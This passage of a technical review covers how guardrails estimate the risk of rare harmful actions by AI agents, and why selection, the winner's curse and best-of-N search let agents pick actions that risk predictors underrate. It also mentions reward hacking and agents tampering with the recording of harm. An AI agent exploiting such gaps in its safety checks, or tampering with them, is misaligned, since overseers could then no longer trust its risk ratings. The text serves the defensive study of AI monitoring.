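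These estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of Yang and colleagues' estimates for the rarest events on GPT-2 were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Samples from an altered model can also miss one of the ways a failure happens. If that way accounts for 90% of failures, most estimates will be about a tenth of the true rate, and nothing in the samples will show the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't be sure from the observed weights that the samples cover every way the event can happen.

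A bigger limitation for a guardrail is that importance sampling requires the probability of each sample under the original process. Researchers can calculate this for a language model's output, so they could estimate how often an agent would propose deleting a table without a backup. Nobody can calculate it for the behavior of a company's servers or a police department, so estimating the chance that the deletion then causes harm requires another method.

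### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that their tests were too small to contain. For each query, they measured the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when every sampled answer is safe, some queries come closer to failure than others. They transformed each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

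ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line predicts the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of e⁻¹⁶ (about one in nine million), and the worst in 1,000 has e⁻⁸ (0.03%). The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast is e⁻⁴ (1.8%) for the worst in 10,000 and e⁻² (14%) for the worst in 100,000, although a developer who tested only 1,000 queries would have seen nothing above 0.03%.

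Most of the experiments measured the chance that Claude models would give one specific answer containing instructions for making a dangerous substance. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest such chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Some of the misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of only 1.5.

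Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their importance-sampling estimates and found the forecasts reliable. But they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions between the test set and the simulated deployment, so the test set contained another wording of nearly every question in deployment.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one question to Llama 3.1 8B, rewording raised the estimated chance from 1.4 in ten million to 1.4 in a thousand. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but sampling answers to the worst rewordings directly gave results in line with the estimates.

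Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they leave changes in that distribution to future work. An agent that chooses its own actions can cause such a change by proposing unusual actions far more often than they appeared in the test.

### When the agent does the choosing

Suppose a predictor gives each action in a large group a 1% chance of causing harm. Of these actions, 90% carry no risk, and the other 10% carry a 10% risk because they skip a backup. The estimate is calibrated across the group, since 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%. But skipping the backup saves time, so an agent trained to finish quickly may propose only the actions that skip it. One in ten of its actions then causes harm, ten times the predicted rate, even though its training never rewarded harm.

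Calibration still limits the average risk of the actions an agent selects. If they come from a share s of the actions rated r, their average risk can't exceed r/s, because the average across all actions rated r is only r. In this example, r is 1% and s is 0.1, so the limit is 10%. If the agent can find the worst action in a thousand, the limit is of little use because r/s is above 100%.

If the predictor can see whether an action makes a backup, calibration within groups (multicalibration) solves the problem by rating actions with a backup at 0% and those without one at 10%. It fails if the agent has information that the predictor lacks. For example, the agent may have read a message, never shown to the predictor, about a broken backup system. In that case, the agent's proposal is itself evidence about the risk. The predictor should therefore receive the agent's identity and a record of its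 earlier proposals, and learn from what followed them.

### The winner's curse

Choosing the option with the best estimate tends to favour options whose estimates are too optimistic. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) discusses earlier research on it in management decisions, where it was also called the optimizer's curse.

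Suppose an agent considers N plans, each with a true risk of 1%, and the predictor's estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of two. The agent proposes the plan with the lowest estimated risk.

| Plans considered | Typical rating of the chosen plan | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.34% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 1% |

A guardrail with a 0.5% threshold would usually block a single plan but allow the one rated safest out of ten. The table assumes that errors in the logarithm of the risk are normally distributed. The largest of N such errors grows roughly like √(2 ln N), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse this kind of selection. Because this growth is slow, much of the error comes from the first few alternatives.

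The predictor in the table isn't calibrated, because plans rated 0.18% have a 1% risk. If its ratings were calibrated and the plans were unrelated, an agent could choose the lowest-rated plan and the risk would still match the rating. But plans for the same task are related, so even calibrated ratings can understate the risk of the chosen plan. Suppose a predictor always rates plan A at 1%. In half of all situations, A's true risk is 2% and the alternative is rated 5%. In the other half, A is safe and the alternative is rated 0.5%. A's rating is calibrated overall, because its risk averages 1%, but an agent that picks the lower-rated plan chooses A only when its risk is 2%.

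Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that the problem can be much larger. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could raise employment above the level under random assignment. A standard method, which trained a model on past outcomes and used it both to choose and to evaluate assignments, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. They also proved that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate and calibrated on past data and a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the choices.

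Their preferred check uses observed outcomes from cases where the new method's choice matches the one a randomised process actually made. Each case is weighted by one over the probability of that choice. The equivalent for a guardrail is to run a random sample of proposals safely and count the harms.

### Searching against a learned predictor

Several experiments have measured what happens when a system generates N candidates and a learned model picks the best, a method called *best-of-N*. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average true quality of the chosen candidate as

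V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

where u is a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality at that rank. As N grows, the formula puts more and more weight on the highest ranks. With N = 64, the chosen candidate comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time. An error confined to that 1% hardly affects any average, but it could decide nearly half the choices.

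Gui and colleagues then examined 13 *reward models*, models trained to score answers, on five tasks where a program could check each answer. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, any search gave lower accuracy than taking one answer at random, and the loss at N = 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points. More search usually did no harm in these tests, but a developer would have to check this separately for each task.

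*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured safety more directly in a robot experiment. A model proposed up to 75 short movements at each step, and a checking program simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to this simulation and used an accurate one to identify which chosen movements were unsafe.

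In one test, the checker chose the most useful movement among those it predicted to be safe, and its errors came from noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects. At the same saved moments, unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidate movements to 161 with 75. Some of the increase may come from moments when none of the first five candidates looked safe, because the count left those out. But in two tests where the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly, unsafe choices that the checker had predicted to be safe also roughly tripled, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

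Search still helped a little overall. Across 60 tasks and all three types of error, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 cut the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. An accurate checker would have cut it to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the benefit. Results were worse for some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving simulated people, the violation rate rose from 10% to 18% between 30 and 75 candidates when the simulated arm responded too strongly. That increase is only four attempts out of 50, and Khattar and colleagues selected this group to illustrate the effect.

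Choosing at random among the high-scoring movements, instead of always taking the top one, reduced violations by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points at its best settings. Refitting the weights on safety and progress improved results with one type of error and worsened them with another.

Training an agent against a learned estimate of harm can cause the same problem. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated harm as a key cause of safety violations during training, and reduces these violations by adding a penalty near situations that were unsafe before. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that harm estimates need more care than reward estimates because an error in estimated reward does no damage as long as the better action still ranks higher, while an underestimate of harm can make an unsafe action appear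 to be within the limit.

### Keeping the ratings right for the agent in use

The most direct remedy is to test the estimates on the agent's own proposals. In the backup example, the operator could take 100 of the agent's proposals rated at a 1% chance of harm and run them on a copy of the system. About ten would cause harm, rather than the predicted one, which is enough to expose the problem. The sample should include proposals that the guardrail blocked, and the agent must not be able to prevent harm from being recorded, as in the tampering that Bengio and colleagues describe.

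The test has to be repeated when the agent changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes this problem in controllers for machines, where a safety threshold set with data from one version isn't directly valid for the next. Its solution is to widen the threshold by the most that an update could change the safety score.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the old data to match the updated agent's choices. If that agent skips the backup in half of its proposals rather than a tenth, the estimated risk rises from 1% to 5%. Reweighting works only if the old data include the same kinds of action and, as *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes, someone can measure the shift.

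Limiting the number of alternatives an agent can choose from also limits the risk that it selects a harmful one. Suppose an agent draws N candidates at random from actions like those in the calibration test, and each is rated as having a 1% chance of harm. On average, N/100 of the candidates would be harmful, so the chance that the chosen one is harmful is at most N%, however the agent chooses. With five candidates the bound is 5%, but with 100 it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The limit should count retries after a block, because each retry adds a candidate whose risk could be underestimated. It is hard to enforce on an agent that compares plans internally before proposing one.

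Wider margins protect against selection that nobody can observe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains a predictor to overestimate the chance of failure, and the agent draws another action whenever the estimate is above a threshold. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several predictors and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation. This helps only where the predictors disagree. Bengio and colleagues' cautious bounds serve a similar purpose. In the backup example, the margin would have to be tenfold, so a guardrail meant to block actions with a risk above 1% would have to block every action rated above 0.1%.

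Selection also makes rare harms harder to test for. Confirming a risk below one in a million takes about three million trials of one agent's proposals with no harm, and updating the agent can make those trials out of date.
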